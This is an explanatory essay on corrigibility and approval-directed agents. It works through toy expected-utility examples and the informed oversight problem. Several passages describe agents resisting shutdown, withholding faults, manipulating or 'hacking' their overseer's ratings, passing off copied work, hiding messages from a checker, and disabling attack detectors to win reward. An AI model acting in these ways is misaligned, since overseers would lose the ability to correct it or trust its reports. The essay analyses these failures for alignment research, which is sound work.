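# Clarifying questions, informing overseers and transparency in act-based corrigibility

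## The three behaviours and how to test a model for them

A corrigible AI system lets people stop it, repair it or change its goals, without resisting or deceiving them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in print in *Corrigibility* because they were worried about agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent will usually achieve less of its current goal if its programmers replace that goal, so by default it has a reason to prevent the change, or to hide that its goal differs from the one they intended. Much of the discussion since has dealt with the simplest form of correction, an off switch that the agent doesn't interfere with.

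The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word "in the broadest possible sense". He would like AI systems that help him to:

- find out whether he built the right AI, and put right whatever he got wrong;
- stay informed about what the AI is doing, without nasty surprises;
- decide better, and get clearer about his own preferences;
- gain resources and keep effective control of them;
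- make sure that his AI systems go on doing all this.

The list ends with "and so on", and an off switch covers little of it. A system could shut down as soon as anyone pressed the button and still never ask what its user wanted, never mention that something had gone wrong, and give a false account of its plans, leaving the user with no way to know when to press it.

Christiano expects agents he calls act-based to have the wider kind of corrigibility without special machinery. An act-based agent chooses each act according to its overseer's short-term preferences about that act, and has no long-term goal of its own. The overseer is the person or group whose judgement the agent should follow and who may correct it. Overseers want the agent to turn off when they press the button, and they do not want it to lie to them. Christiano argues that an agent can predict these preferences without a very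 accurate model of the overseer. It is less obvious that such predictions will make an agent ask questions or report faults, and formal models of correctable agents differ considerably on this point. Comparing these models requires more precise definitions than the list provides.

### Clarification, informing and transparency

Clarification means asking the overseer what he or she wants, when that is unclear, before acting. It is a small part of the help with preferences on Christiano's list, which might also include laying out options or arguing with people to help them understand their own wishes, but it is the easiest part to find in a model. The agent must be unsure about something the overseer wants, have an action that brings an answer before the act that matters, and sometimes choose that action. An agent that only watches people and infers what they like does not clarify in this sense.

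The idea is older than Christiano's post. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas, and the first was "inductive ambiguity identification", which means getting a learning system to notice when its training data fit more than one concept. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with much material on AI alignment, gives a common example in its entry *Corrigibility*. Somebody trains a classifier to detect tanks, but the photographs with tanks happen to be darker than the ones without, so "tank" and "low light" both fit the data. Ideally, the system would ask the user which they meant instead of settling for a blend of the two.

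Informing means volunteering facts that the overseer would want to know, including the agent's own errors and the side effects of its actions. A model contains this behaviour only if the agent knows something the overseer does not and sends a message that nobody requested. The facts must be ones the overseer would want, because otherwise an agent could pass by reporting trivia, or by choosing the true facts most likely to push the overseer towards a certain decision.

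That last possibility is a difficulty for any definition. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong argued that if an AI could talk anyone into anything in one pleasant hour, no list of incorrigible behaviours could be complete. He added that nobody had solved even the smaller problem of getting informative or accurate answers. Christiano granted in reply that the concept of corrigibility, if there is a useful one, "has definitely not been pinned down yet". A test for informing can therefore show that a model's agent passes on the right facts, but it cannot by itself rule out that the agent chose those facts, or their wording, to influence the overseer.

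Transparency means stating plans and reasons truthfully and leaving them open to inspection. Christiano's list doesn't include the word, but its first item depends on transparency, because people need a true account of why an AI acts as it does to find out whether they built the right one. In a model, transparency requires that some plan or belief guides the agent's act, that the overseer has a way to see it or hear about it, and that what the overseer sees or hears matches it.

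Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, took Christiano's list to require close to human skill at modelling a user and spotting ambiguity. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he doubted that an AI could acquire such skill by Christiano's methods. Christiano replied that he had meant help to the best of the system's abilities, with no fixed threshold, though he added that even this was not exactly right and that he had no simple definition. They also discussed an AI that is told to make money and hacks into its user's bank without knowing that the user would object. Christiano counted this as incompetence, which would become incorrigibility if the AI hid the hack because it expected correction, or if it cut back its usual ways of asking for feedback and informing people. Another participant in the discussion under Dai's post classed the same case as a failure of intent, and noted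 that the AI had not asked clarifying questions about its understanding of the user's morals.

That disagreement is hard to settle for real systems. It matters less in formal models, where the agent usually reasons without error. If such an agent fails to ask, the cause must be its objective, its beliefs or the rules of the model rather than poor reasoning.

### Passive and proactive transparency

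One condition in Arbital's definition of corrigibility is that the agent doesn't try to hide its thinking from the people who build or run it. This is passive transparency, which demands very little of the agent because people have to inspect its reasoning themselves. Arbital includes active help, such as rebuilding a broken shutdown button, only in a "stronger form" of corrigibility. The main specification leaves it out because people might prefer an AI that takes no active part in their attempts to shut it down.

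Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the opposite view. He counts proactive communication about thoughts and plans among the more prominent signs of corrigibility, and he thinks that aiming for a passive agent is unproductive. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) restates his underlying position that the agent's overriding aim should be to empower the people it serves to guide, correct and control it. Silence usually works against that aim, because people cannot correct what they have not heard about. Harms does recognise that interruptions can be a burden. In one of his stories, an agent keeps a searchable journal of all its thoughts for its owner, and separately judges which are worth the owner's attention.

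Arbital's caution has some merit, because an agent that decides what to report, when and in what words has more influence over its overseer than one whose records are simply open to inspection. The entry lists as an open problem how an AI can describe the predicted result of an action without searching through all possible messages for the one with the greatest effect on the reader. But passive transparency depends on the overseer reading the records, and the more an agent does, the more of its log will go unread. An agent can also have either property, transparency or informing, without the other. For example, it might report every fault it finds and still hide its reasons for acting. So it makes sense to test for them separately, looking for open and truthful plans under transparency and unrequested reports under informing.

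Corrigibility has included a limited duty to report from the start. Soares and colleagues say that a corrigible agent should tend to repair safety measures that break, "or at least to notify programmers". This duty covers only safety measures, and it is missing from their mathematics, where none of the five conditions on the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button requires the agent to report anything. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, which an agent could do without ever volunteering information.

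### The file-clearing example

Most of the formal models use expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent considers better. When the agent doesn't know which outcome an action will bring, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

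Suppose an agent clearing space on a disk finds a folder. It gives a probability of 0.9 that the folder is disposable and 0.1 that the overseer still needs it. Deleting a disposable folder is worth +10, deleting a needed one is worth −40, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. The agent can also ask the overseer, who knows the answer and gives it truthfully, but asking takes up the overseer's time, which subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome.

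| Action | Folder is disposable (0.9) | Folder is needed (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | +10 | −40 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as the answer requires | +9 | −1 | 8 |

Deleting the folder at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If the agent asks first, it deletes the folder in nine cases out of ten and leaves it in the tenth, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8. The agent asks because that has the higher expected value.

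This gain is called the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts. Here a free answer would raise the expected utility from 5 to 9, so the answer is worth 4, and the agent will ask as long as the disutility of asking is less than that. The whole gain comes from the one case in ten in which the answer changes what the agent does. If no possible answer could change the act, the information would be worth nothing, and the agent would not ask if asking had any disutility.

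Whether the agent should ask also depends on the probability *p* that the folder is disposable. Deleting at once is worth 50*p* − 40, and asking is worth 10*p* − 1, so asking beats both deleting and doing nothing when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.975. Above that range the agent deletes without asking. At 0.98, for example, deleting is worth 9 and asking 8.8, so the agent doesn't ask even if the overseer would have liked to hear about the remaining two per cent.

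An agent can also lose its reason to ask by treating its own estimate as settled, as Christiano argues in the exchange with Dai. Let V be the agent's best guess at the user's values. An agent that simply does what is best according to V has no use for further information about those values, because it takes V as given. Christiano would have the agent consider instead what it should do given that V is its best guess. In the folder case, an agent that takes "disposable" as settled values deletion at 10 and asking at 9, so it deletes. An agent that keeps its one-in-ten doubt values deletion at 5 and asking at 8, so it asks. Christiano adds that doubt alone isn't enough. The agent must also represent V as an estimate of *the user's* values, because that is what makes the user's answer evidence about V.

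While looking at the folder, the agent notices that a backup has failed. Nobody asked about backups, but the agent can tell that the overseer would certainly want to know. However, the failure changes none of the numbers in the table, and the table includes no payoff for mentioning it or for keeping quiet.

In this example, the agent clarifies by asking about the folder and informs by sending an unprompted message about the backup. It is transparent if anyone who asks or opens the log gets a true account of what it is about to do and why, including the one-in-ten chance that the overseer needs the folder.

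### Four verdicts

A behaviour is *derived* if it follows from the agent's objective. The agent could have acted otherwise and the objective doesn't reward the behaviour itself, but the agent still does best by choosing it. Asking about the folder is derived only for probabilities inside the range above. Derived behaviours nearly always depend on conditions like this, and the verdict should state them.

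A behaviour is *assumed* if the rules of the model fix it. For example, if the overseer could read the agent's probabilities directly before every act, the agent would be transparent in every run of the model. But it would never have the chance to lie, so the model would provide no evidence about whether it would lie if it could. The file-clearing example also makes assumptions, since its rules let the agent ask and guarantee an honest answer from the overseer. The calculation explains only why the agent chooses to ask.

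Behaviours can also be *added*, as separate terms in the objective. An agent that gets +2 for each fault it reports will report the failed backup, but it won't if that term is removed. If faults are easy to cause, the term also gives the agent a reason to cause some. Soares and colleagues raise a related objection to penalties for deception. If the agent still benefits when its programmers hold a false belief, the penalty gives it a reason to search for ways of creating that belief that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. They would prefer a design in which the agent never has an incentive to deceive. This is a good reason to distinguish added behaviours from derived ones, even where the two look alike from outside.

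A behaviour is *absent* when it does not occur, either because the model has no action that would amount to it or because the agent has no reason to take that action. In the file-clearing example, with the payoffs in the table, the agent asks about the folder and deletes it if the overseer agrees. Informing is absent because the agent has no reason to mention the backup. Transparency is absent because the example includes no account of the agent's plans.

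## Approval-directed agents

In the file-clearing example, the agent said nothing about the failed backup because none of its payoffs depended on telling anyone. That could change if the agent chose its acts based on the overseer's opinion of each one. Christiano described a design of this kind in *Approval directed agents* (2014), three years before his post on corrigibility, and his later argument about correction builds on it.

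### The approval rule

The essay describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action *a*, Arthur estimates the rating *R*(*a*), between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected *R*(*a*). This calculation has the same form as the one for the folder, but it uses Hugh's rating of the action instead of the value of the outcome.

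Christiano imagines a system that can assign probabilities to sentences in ordinary language, and a program that uses it to estimate how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. Because those hours are hypothetical, Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself and can oversee many agents at once. His judgement of a choice that Arthur makes in a millisecond can still rest on long deliberation.

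This is why people describe act-based agents as following "short-term preferences on reflection". Wei Dai (2019) explains the phrase in *List of resolved confusions about IDA*. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's plan for having people train stronger AI systems with help from weaker ones.) By "preferences", Christiano usually means what a person would want after thinking for a long time with good assistance, rather than what they would say today. "Short-term" means only that these preferences concern the next act or the near future. A reader of Dai's list compared this to a chess program, whose long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move it favours before searching far, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it favours after a long search.

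Christiano has good reason to include reflection, because people who want to be well informed often can't tell whether they are, and their present satisfaction is a poor guide. The overseer in the file-clearing example doesn't know that the backup has failed, and would see nothing wrong with an agent that kept quiet. A Hugh who "understood the current situation" would know about the failure and rate silence low, so an Arthur that predicts this Hugh's rating will report it. A false entry in the log would get a low rating for the same reason. Informing and truthfulness both follow from approval here, but only on the assumption that Hugh knows whatever Arthur knows. Real overseers often don't know everything their agents know, which is the problem of informed oversight.

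### Corrigibility without special machinery

In his 2017 post, Christiano argues that such an agent will be corrigible if its overseers want it to be. He calls an agent benign if it optimises in accordance with people's preferences. A benign act-based agent takes into account their short-term preferences, including their preference for it to be corrigible. If people are on average unhappy with how corrigible the agent is, by construction it has misjudged what they prefer. The design needs no component for off switches. Arthur turns off when Hugh presses the button because Hugh prefers that. The press doesn't have to give Arthur new evidence, and nobody has to balance Arthur's incentives so that it is willing to stop.

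This is at odds with Stephen Omohundro's older claim that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, an incentive that Soares and his colleagues looked for ways to remove. Omohundro treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as a somewhat pathological exception. Christiano suspects that such agents will be the norm among powerful AI systems, because overseers have views on whether an agent should protect its utility function.

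The argument's main claim is that Arthur needs only a rough model of Hugh. Without that claim, the argument amounts to little more than the statement that an agent which knows what people want, and acts on it, will do what they want. Deliberate deception should be especially easy to rule out. If Arthur is considering an action because it would mislead Hugh, Arthur already knows that it would mislead him and can predict that he would object.

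Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2015 paper with Soares, suggested that this prediction looks easy only to humans. Christiano disagreed. He thinks that working out whether a described plan misleads somebody is objectively fairly easy compared with devising a clever deception, so an agent capable of the deception should also be capable of the prediction. This reply is reasonable, but of the three behaviours it suits transparency best, because an agent that lies is aware of the lie. An agent that fails to mention a backup may never have considered whether to mention it. To ask good clarifying questions, Arthur must also predict which of its many small doubts Hugh would want to hear about, and that takes knowing more about Hugh than that he dislikes lies.

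Yudkowsky also worried that a predictor might learn that Hugh approves of whatever maximises expected utility, combine this with a slightly wrong idea of utility, and conclude that Hugh would approve of something that kills him. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the real question is how hard it would be for a machine to notice that. Ryan Carey, who later co-wrote *Human Control*, argued that small errors may be harmless if an agent picks from the range of things people normally do, but that an agent searching for the highest score may choose unusual actions for which its predictions fail. Christiano says his argument mostly applies to situations like those in the training data. For other situations he relies on adversarial training, which means deliberately searching for cases where the system goes wrong, and he grants that learned corrigibility does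 not adequately protect against such failures. Carey's point therefore stands until someone shows that adversarial training works.

Dai notes that an agent could correctly learn that its user wants it to be corrigible now and still behave incorrigibly, because it wrongly infers what the user would want on reflection. Such an agent might resist Hugh's attempt to press the button because it thinks a wiser Hugh would leave it running. Christiano answered that designers may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases, even where people wouldn't prefer it on reflection. That is sensible, but it would add to the approval rule a small piece of the special machinery that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

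### The basin of attraction

Christiano also argued in 2017 that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction". Designers only need to get close enough, and the system will then move towards acceptable behaviour as AI systems help to design their successors. He compares this with walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. His reasoning is that an agent generally prefers to build agents that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of Hugh's values, the distortion will persist or get worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share *Hugh's* preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it can tell that Hugh would like the approximation to improve.

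This picture depends largely on clarification. Christiano has written elsewhere that an act-based agent with a slightly wrong idea of what people want will still do things like ask the user questions and avoid manipulating them, and that these behaviours eventually lead it to the right idea. If so, the basin includes only those mistaken agents that keep asking. An agent that wrongly thinks Hugh dislikes questions would not be able to correct its mistake this way.

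Dai raised a different problem in discussion with Christiano. Suppose an AI tries to make its arguments as easy to understand as possible, which happens to make them very convincing. The user asks questions, gets honest answers, and ends up believing something false. Because he is content with his new belief, he has no reason to correct the system. Stuart Armstrong had already asked whether an agent should be corrigible to the user as he was at the start or as he is now. Christiano replied that if anyone had asked him beforehand whether he wanted his AI to make him adopt some value without his knowledge, he would have said no, however pleasant the conversation. This answer covers an AI that sets out to persuade the user, but in Dai's case the persuasion is a side effect.

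The metaphor has lost some support recently. Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about engineers who test a design, understand its faults and fix them. On that description, the engineers make the corrections, and corrigibility is needed only to keep the agent from interfering. Max Harms, whose own proposal used the metaphor, now thinks it hides a critical difficulty, which is that making a system more corrigible might require a new architecture and an almost entirely new mind, and a change that large could move it out of the basin. Dai, who had found Christiano's argument persuasive, asked in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) whether human values might have such a basin too. If they do, corrigibility loses part of its special appeal. Christiano offered the claim only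 as an informal simplification, and it is best read as a hypothesis about how certain systems would develop.

### How Hugh's ratings produce questions

This leaves open whether Arthur will ask about the folder. The bridge example in Christiano's essay helps answer that question, although he uses it to explain how an overseer should rate.

Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse. He also thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh rates the action that is in fact best 1 and all others 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Under these ratings, a fatal crossing is no worse than an unnecessary delay, because both get 0.

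Christiano gives two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can rate actions by what was best given what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect how good or bad the outcomes are, with a very low rating for a collapse and only a small penalty for too much caution. The penalty has to be very small in this case. For example, a collapse could get 0, a safe crossing 1, and staying put 1 if the bridge would have collapsed and 0.995 if it was safe. Staying put then has an expected rating of about 0.995, compared with 0.99 for crossing. With a penalty of 0.02 instead of 0.005, Arthur would cross.

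The folder works the same way, with a 0.9 probability that it is disposable. The table gives each action's expected rating under the three ways of rating. The last row uses the values from the file-clearing example, rescaled so that −40 becomes 0 and +10 becomes 1.

| How Hugh rates | Delete at once | Leave it | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is best in hindsight, 0 for the rest | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
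| 1 for the action that was best given what Arthur knew, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By the value of the outcome | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

If Hugh rates by hindsight, Arthur deletes the folder without asking. Asking can't get a rating above 0, because it would have been quicker to delete the folder at once if it is disposable, or to leave it alone if Hugh needs it. A question always looks like a waste of time to someone who already knows the answer, so rating by hindsight discourages questions when they are most useful, which is when the overseer knows something the agent doesn't.

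Arthur asks under either of Christiano's remedies. The approval rule is identical in all three rows, so clarification in this model comes from how the overseer rates. When Hugh rates asking highly because it was the best thing to do in Arthur's position, the behaviour is derived, conditional on his rating this way. Hugh can also make Arthur ask in more cases by giving asking the higher rating even when Arthur is 98% sure that the folder is disposable.

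To rate Arthur by what he knew, Hugh must know what that was. Christiano says rating is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why. He suggests that Hugh could have enough time and resources to study Arthur's thoughts, or that different instances of the hypothetical Hugh could pass on what they learn as those thoughts develop. Arthur's thoughts could also stay comprehensible because Hugh approves only of internal changes that someone can explain to him. Transparency is therefore partly an assumption of the model. Hugh's dislike of lies gives Arthur a reason to be truthful, but Hugh's ratings are good enough to encourage questions only if he can already see Arthur's reasoning.

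Christiano also gives a more modest example from his own programming. He had written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases "method A" or "method B" and trained a model to predict his choice. The program could then have used the model to choose a method and to decide when to ask him for more labels.

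### Consultation when Arthur already knows the answer

In the essay, Christiano says that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh, even if Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants. This goes beyond rating each act on its merits, and it ensures that Arthur will also seek guidance when it wrongly believes it knows what Hugh wants.

When Arthur feels certain about a folder, it expects no answer to change what it does, so by its own estimate the value of information can never justify asking. But suppose Arthur is wrong about one in twenty of these folders. Deleting them all without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 per folder on average, while asking every time is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 1 = 8.5. Asking is better by one point, but Arthur can't calculate this from its own beliefs, because those beliefs contain the error.

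Hugh's ratings avoid this problem because they give Arthur a reason to ask that doesn't depend on its opinion of the folder. Arthur only has to predict that Hugh wants to be consulted before anyone deletes files of this kind. That is easier than predicting which files he needs, but the safeguard fails if Arthur gets both predictions wrong. Every consultation also takes up some of the time that automation was meant to save Hugh, which is presumably why Christiano writes "sometimes" and limits the advice to high stakes.

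Consulting Hugh like this is closer to an added behaviour than a derived one, because Hugh rewards the asking itself. But Arthur, unlike an agent that gets a fixed bonus for reporting faults, has little reason to create doubts just to ask about them, because Hugh would also rate the act of creating them.

### Whether Arthur has a goal after all

An agent that takes the highest-rated action is still maximising a score, and several readers have wondered whether Christiano had only renamed the goal. Issa Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects their doubts, which fall into two kinds. Some think that approval will cause the same trouble as any other goal, because the agent will try to trick its overseer, Hugh, into approving. Others expect that the best way to predict Hugh will involve goal-directed processes inside the agent, which could eventually overpower the approval-seeking layer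 around them.

Arthur considers only how Hugh would rate its next action. An agent that wanted to maximize its total ratings over a month might fill the disk with junk so that it could earn approval each day for deleting some. Arthur would not, because Hugh would rate filling the disk poorly and Arthur ignores later ratings. Arthur could bring about something Hugh would hate only through a series of actions, each of which Hugh would rate highly.

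As Rice points out, how much protection this gives depends on what counts as one action. Christiano's examples range from a single bit sent to a motor to something as broad as "help me stay in control". One critic of the essay objected that Hugh can't really approve of very small actions. If Arthur proposes to move its foot, hours of thought won't tell Hugh much, even if the movement is the first step toward releasing a virus. Very large actions have the opposite problem, because one could contain a whole plan for seizing control. Christiano replied that approval should apply at every level, and that Arthur must learn to predict judgements that depend on Hugh's goals. This moves the complexity of human values into Arthur's predictions, as Christiano intended, but Hugh still has to recognise what a small step will lead to.

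Christiano proposes that Arthur's internal decisions should follow the same rule. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly, not because the calculation helps to win approval. Christiano thinks this could work better than maximising approval directly. Hugh may rate some bad actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and an agent that maximises his approval might find those actions and take them. An agent whose internal decisions are also approval-directed wouldn't search for them, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. Arthur can't apply the rule at every step, since a computer can't consult Hugh's opinion before moving each piece of data. Christiano says that the lowest-level decisions follow simple instructions and rules of thumb, as they do in goal-directed agents.

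He was less sure that anyone could build an approval-directed agent. In 2014 he called this probably the most important open question about the proposal, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. In later comments he said his largest concern was that approval-direction built up from small approved steps might be more brittle than goal-direction built up from small goals.

### Ratings won by manipulation

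In the version of the proposal that is easiest to build, Hugh types in ratings for some actions after they happen, and Arthur learns to predict the ratings from these examples. This version is also the easiest to attack. Christiano wrote that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", but a reader objected that Arthur could show Hugh an argument that hijacks his mind and makes him give the top rating.

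Christiano's reply turns on which ratings Arthur compares. Suppose there are two actions, leaving Hugh alone and hacking his mind, with these ratings:

| Who gives the rating | Leave Hugh alone | Hack Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after a hack | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximises its next reward hacks Hugh, because it would receive 1.0 from a hacked Hugh and 0.8 from an untouched one. Arthur instead estimates a single probability, *q*, that the ratings will come from a hacked Hugh, and applies it to both actions. The expected rating is then 0.8 − 0.7*q* for leaving Hugh alone and 0.1 + 0.9*q* for hacking him, so Arthur hacks only if *q* is above about 0.44.

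This is an improvement, but it is still uncomfortable because *q* depends on what Arthur expects itself to do. If Arthur expects to leave Hugh alone, *q* is near zero and it leaves him alone, but if it expects to hack him, *q* is near one and it hacks him. Christiano conceded that such a belief could become a self-fulfilling prophecy and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to settle which belief came true. He relied more on two other protections. Designers can make actions too small to contain a complete attack, and they can define the rating of an action as what Hugh would say if Arthur did not take it. Under that definition, a Hugh who hasn't been hacked rates the hack, so the first row of the table applies and Arthur leaves him alone.

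The definition doesn't help if the description of an action is itself manipulative. Another reader imagined a simulated Hugh who reads about every possible plan and sets a dial to show his approval. The reader pointed out that a long enough search would find a description that brainwashes him. Christiano wants Arthur to search over individual actions rather than long plans, which makes finding such a description less likely. He also wants Hugh to be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, so the scheme's safety depends on how capable the overseer is.

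### The stand-in for Hugh, and its limits

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) compares approval-direction with other designs to explain what it might achieve. A standard reinforcement learner acts to increase its predicted reward, so it has an incentive to tamper with the source of that reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. Designers can avoid it by having the agent judge each plan with its current utility function, which will usually give a low score to plans that change that function. The hard problem is that if the utility function measures how much a human likes the result, the agent can still manipulate the human. An approval-directed agent deals with this in a similar way. It has the human as he is now judge each action, and because he hasn't been brainwashed yet, he gives a low score to brainwashing him.

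Demski saw two difficulties, one in trusting the learned model of the human's judgement and the other in making an agent that considers one action at a time competitive with systems that plan ahead. Steven Byrnes (2026) discusses both in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. An AI system might evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far more than people could inspect, so a learned model must judge them, and its judgements may differ from the real person's. He also restates the second difficulty as a limit on competence. An AI working on futuristic nanotechnology may come up with ideas that its supervisor has never heard of, and an imitation of that supervisor will be unable to judge them.

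Christiano expected the substitute to fail gently in most cases. He argues that if a bored Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would act half-heartedly and somebody would soon notice, whereas an agent with the wrong goal has reasons to hide the mistake. He also prefers that Arthur predict what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk rather than after very long reflection, which might change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he was living in a simulation. He adds that Hugh's approval of "consult Hugh" should limit the damage if Arthur badly misunderstands him. These replies are plausible for random errors but weaker against Carey's objection, because an agent that searches for high ratings will tend to find the errors that favour bad actions.

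Christiano accepts that an action must look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the agent's competence. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves Hugh would think good, which may not be the best ones. But Hugh's hypothetical judgement can be much better than his everyday judgement, because he can think for longer, use computers and assistants, and rate smaller steps. In chess, he might rate each choice of which line to explore instead of the final move, and billions of such choices could produce play far better than his own.

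In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano suggests that Hugh could also consult Arthur while evaluating one of Arthur's proposals. With this help and a long time to think, Hugh can oversee an agent slightly smarter than himself, which can then help oversee an even smarter one. If each step works, the limit on competence rises as the agents get smarter. But each step depends on honest and informative advice from Arthur, so the method needs informing and transparency before it can help secure them.

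### Pride in honesty

Byrnes doesn't believe that Christiano's training methods would produce very powerful AI, and he wants to keep the idea of approval-direction without them. His evidence comes from human psychology. For example, Alex might take pride in being honest because he greatly admires someone, again called Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. Hugh might well be impressed once the trick had worked, but the Hugh whom Alex imagines while deciding is appalled by the plan, which makes it immediately unattractive to Alex.

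Byrnes thinks the imagined Hugh plays the same role in Alex's thinking as the overseer does in Arthur's. He attributes this to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when they see themselves as being the way someone they admire would want them to be. He argues that if human brains can work like this, approval-direction is compatible with powerful general intelligence, and something similar may be possible in an AI whose learning resembles the brain's. In such an AI, honesty might stand for a larger set of traits, including obedience, integrity and forthrightness.

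The analogy is good evidence that the mechanism can exist, but much weaker evidence that anyone could rely on it. Byrnes admits that Alex might still deceive Hugh if other considerations outweighed his pride. Both of Demski's difficulties also appear in the human case. Alex acts on his *belief* that Hugh values honesty, which could be false. In the discussion, Dai asked what would correct an imagined approver who had drifted away from what is actually good, since he might never receive feedback from the real world. As for competence, Byrnes notes that a physicist may draw this kind of pride from a religious figure or even a cartoon character, neither of whom could assess a paper on string theory. The admired figure influences how the physicist behaves, but the ideas must come from somewhere else. An AI built on this pattern would have approval to keep it honest and some other process to make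 it capable, and someone would still have to show that the other process didn't bypass the approval. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a solution.

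## Informed oversight and eliciting latent knowledge

The approval rule leads Arthur to report faults only if Hugh knows everything Arthur knows, but a real person rating an agent's work has often seen less than the agent has.

An agent in that position can get a higher rating by withholding any fact that would make the overseer think worse of an action, because the overseer then rates the action as it appears. The overseer would object to the silence too, but only after learning what it concealed. This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile and doesn't plan to deceive anyone. Training that reinforces highly rated behaviour will reinforce silence whenever silence leads to a higher rating, whatever the trainers intended.

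### The copied artwork

In 2016, Christiano described the informed oversight problem as an interaction between an agent, A, and an overseer, B. A acts, B rates the action, and training makes A choose actions that B rates highly. B is more intelligent than A, so one might expect B to notice anything bad that A does.

His example of why this doesn't follow is an agent, A, that has to produce an original artwork. A could copy one instead, such as a story from an obscure book. A would know the source, but B sees only the finished story and would have to search through every book to find where it came from. That may be impossible even if B could have written a better story than A.

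Suppose B would rate A's own best effort 0.6 and a copied masterpiece 0.9, or 0 if B recognises it as a copy. If B recognises copies with probability *c*, copying has an expected rating of 0.9 × (1 − *c*), so A does better by copying whenever *c* is below one third. B's taste and disapproval of plagiarism don't change this, because B's rating cannot depend on a fact B doesn't know.

Jessica Taylor's *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states the problem more precisely. A strong agent B has a utility function U, and a weaker agent A produces an output *y* and receives the reward B(*y*). If B(*y*) is an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict which way B's estimate will err, then A maximises U by maximising its reward. An efficient estimate is difficult to achieve even when B is smarter, because A may have thoughts while producing *y* that B never has.

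Her examples all involve things that are easy to make and hard to check. In one, A solves a Sudoku and hands over part of the solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions don't match A's fragment, so B can't tell whether the fragment belongs to any full solution. In another, B wants cat pictures without hidden messages but can't detect them, so B must give every cat picture the same score, and A has no reason to leave the messages out.

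The simplest version uses a one-way function such as SHA-256, which scrambles an input so that nobody can feasibly recover it from the output. B wants strings that come from inputs beginning with 111. A can pick such an input and scramble it, but B sees only the result and can't tell whether it came from such an input. Being smarter than A doesn't help B unless B is smart enough to reverse the function.

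Dai told Christiano that he hadn't understood why it mattered whether an AI plagiarized or made original art. Christiano answered with the example of an AI that defends a computer system. Its user gives it a high reward when nobody appears to have attacked him, so the AI searches for actions that will lead him to conclude that nobody did. One such action is to undermine the mechanisms that would have detected an attack. Similarly, an AI that is supposed to acquire resources for the user could convince him that he has resources when he has none.

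### An overseer who knows everything the agent knows

In his later restatement, Christiano asks that B know everything A knows, as well as being intelligent. He calls the general form of this property universality. Roughly, an overseer is universal with respect to a class of agents if we would trust its beliefs, even where they contradicted our own, whatever we learned about the beliefs of those agents.

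Suppose such an overseer, B, rewards each action *a* with the utility that B expects from it, E[U(*a*)], and A always takes the action with the higher reward. If A chooses *a*₁ over *a*₂, then B expects *a*₁ to have the higher utility. Since we trust B's beliefs over A's and over our own, we must also expect *a*₁ to be the better choice. In the case of the artwork, A knows that the story is a copy, so B knows it too and gives the copy a reward of 0.

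The argument holds, but nearly all the difficulty is in its premise. Training adjusts A over many examples, and A learns to reason about the world because doing so helps it earn rewards. B can study the same examples, but Christiano sees no guarantee that whatever explicit procedure B uses will capture everything A learned from them.

It is also hard to say what A knows, since A may hide a belief when asked. Christiano therefore counts any belief as A's knowledge if a reasonable method would ascribe it to A, for instance after inspecting its code and memory. "Reasonable" has to exclude methods that work out the answer themselves. A program that answers "yes" to every question will say "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but nobody should credit it with knowing the theorem.

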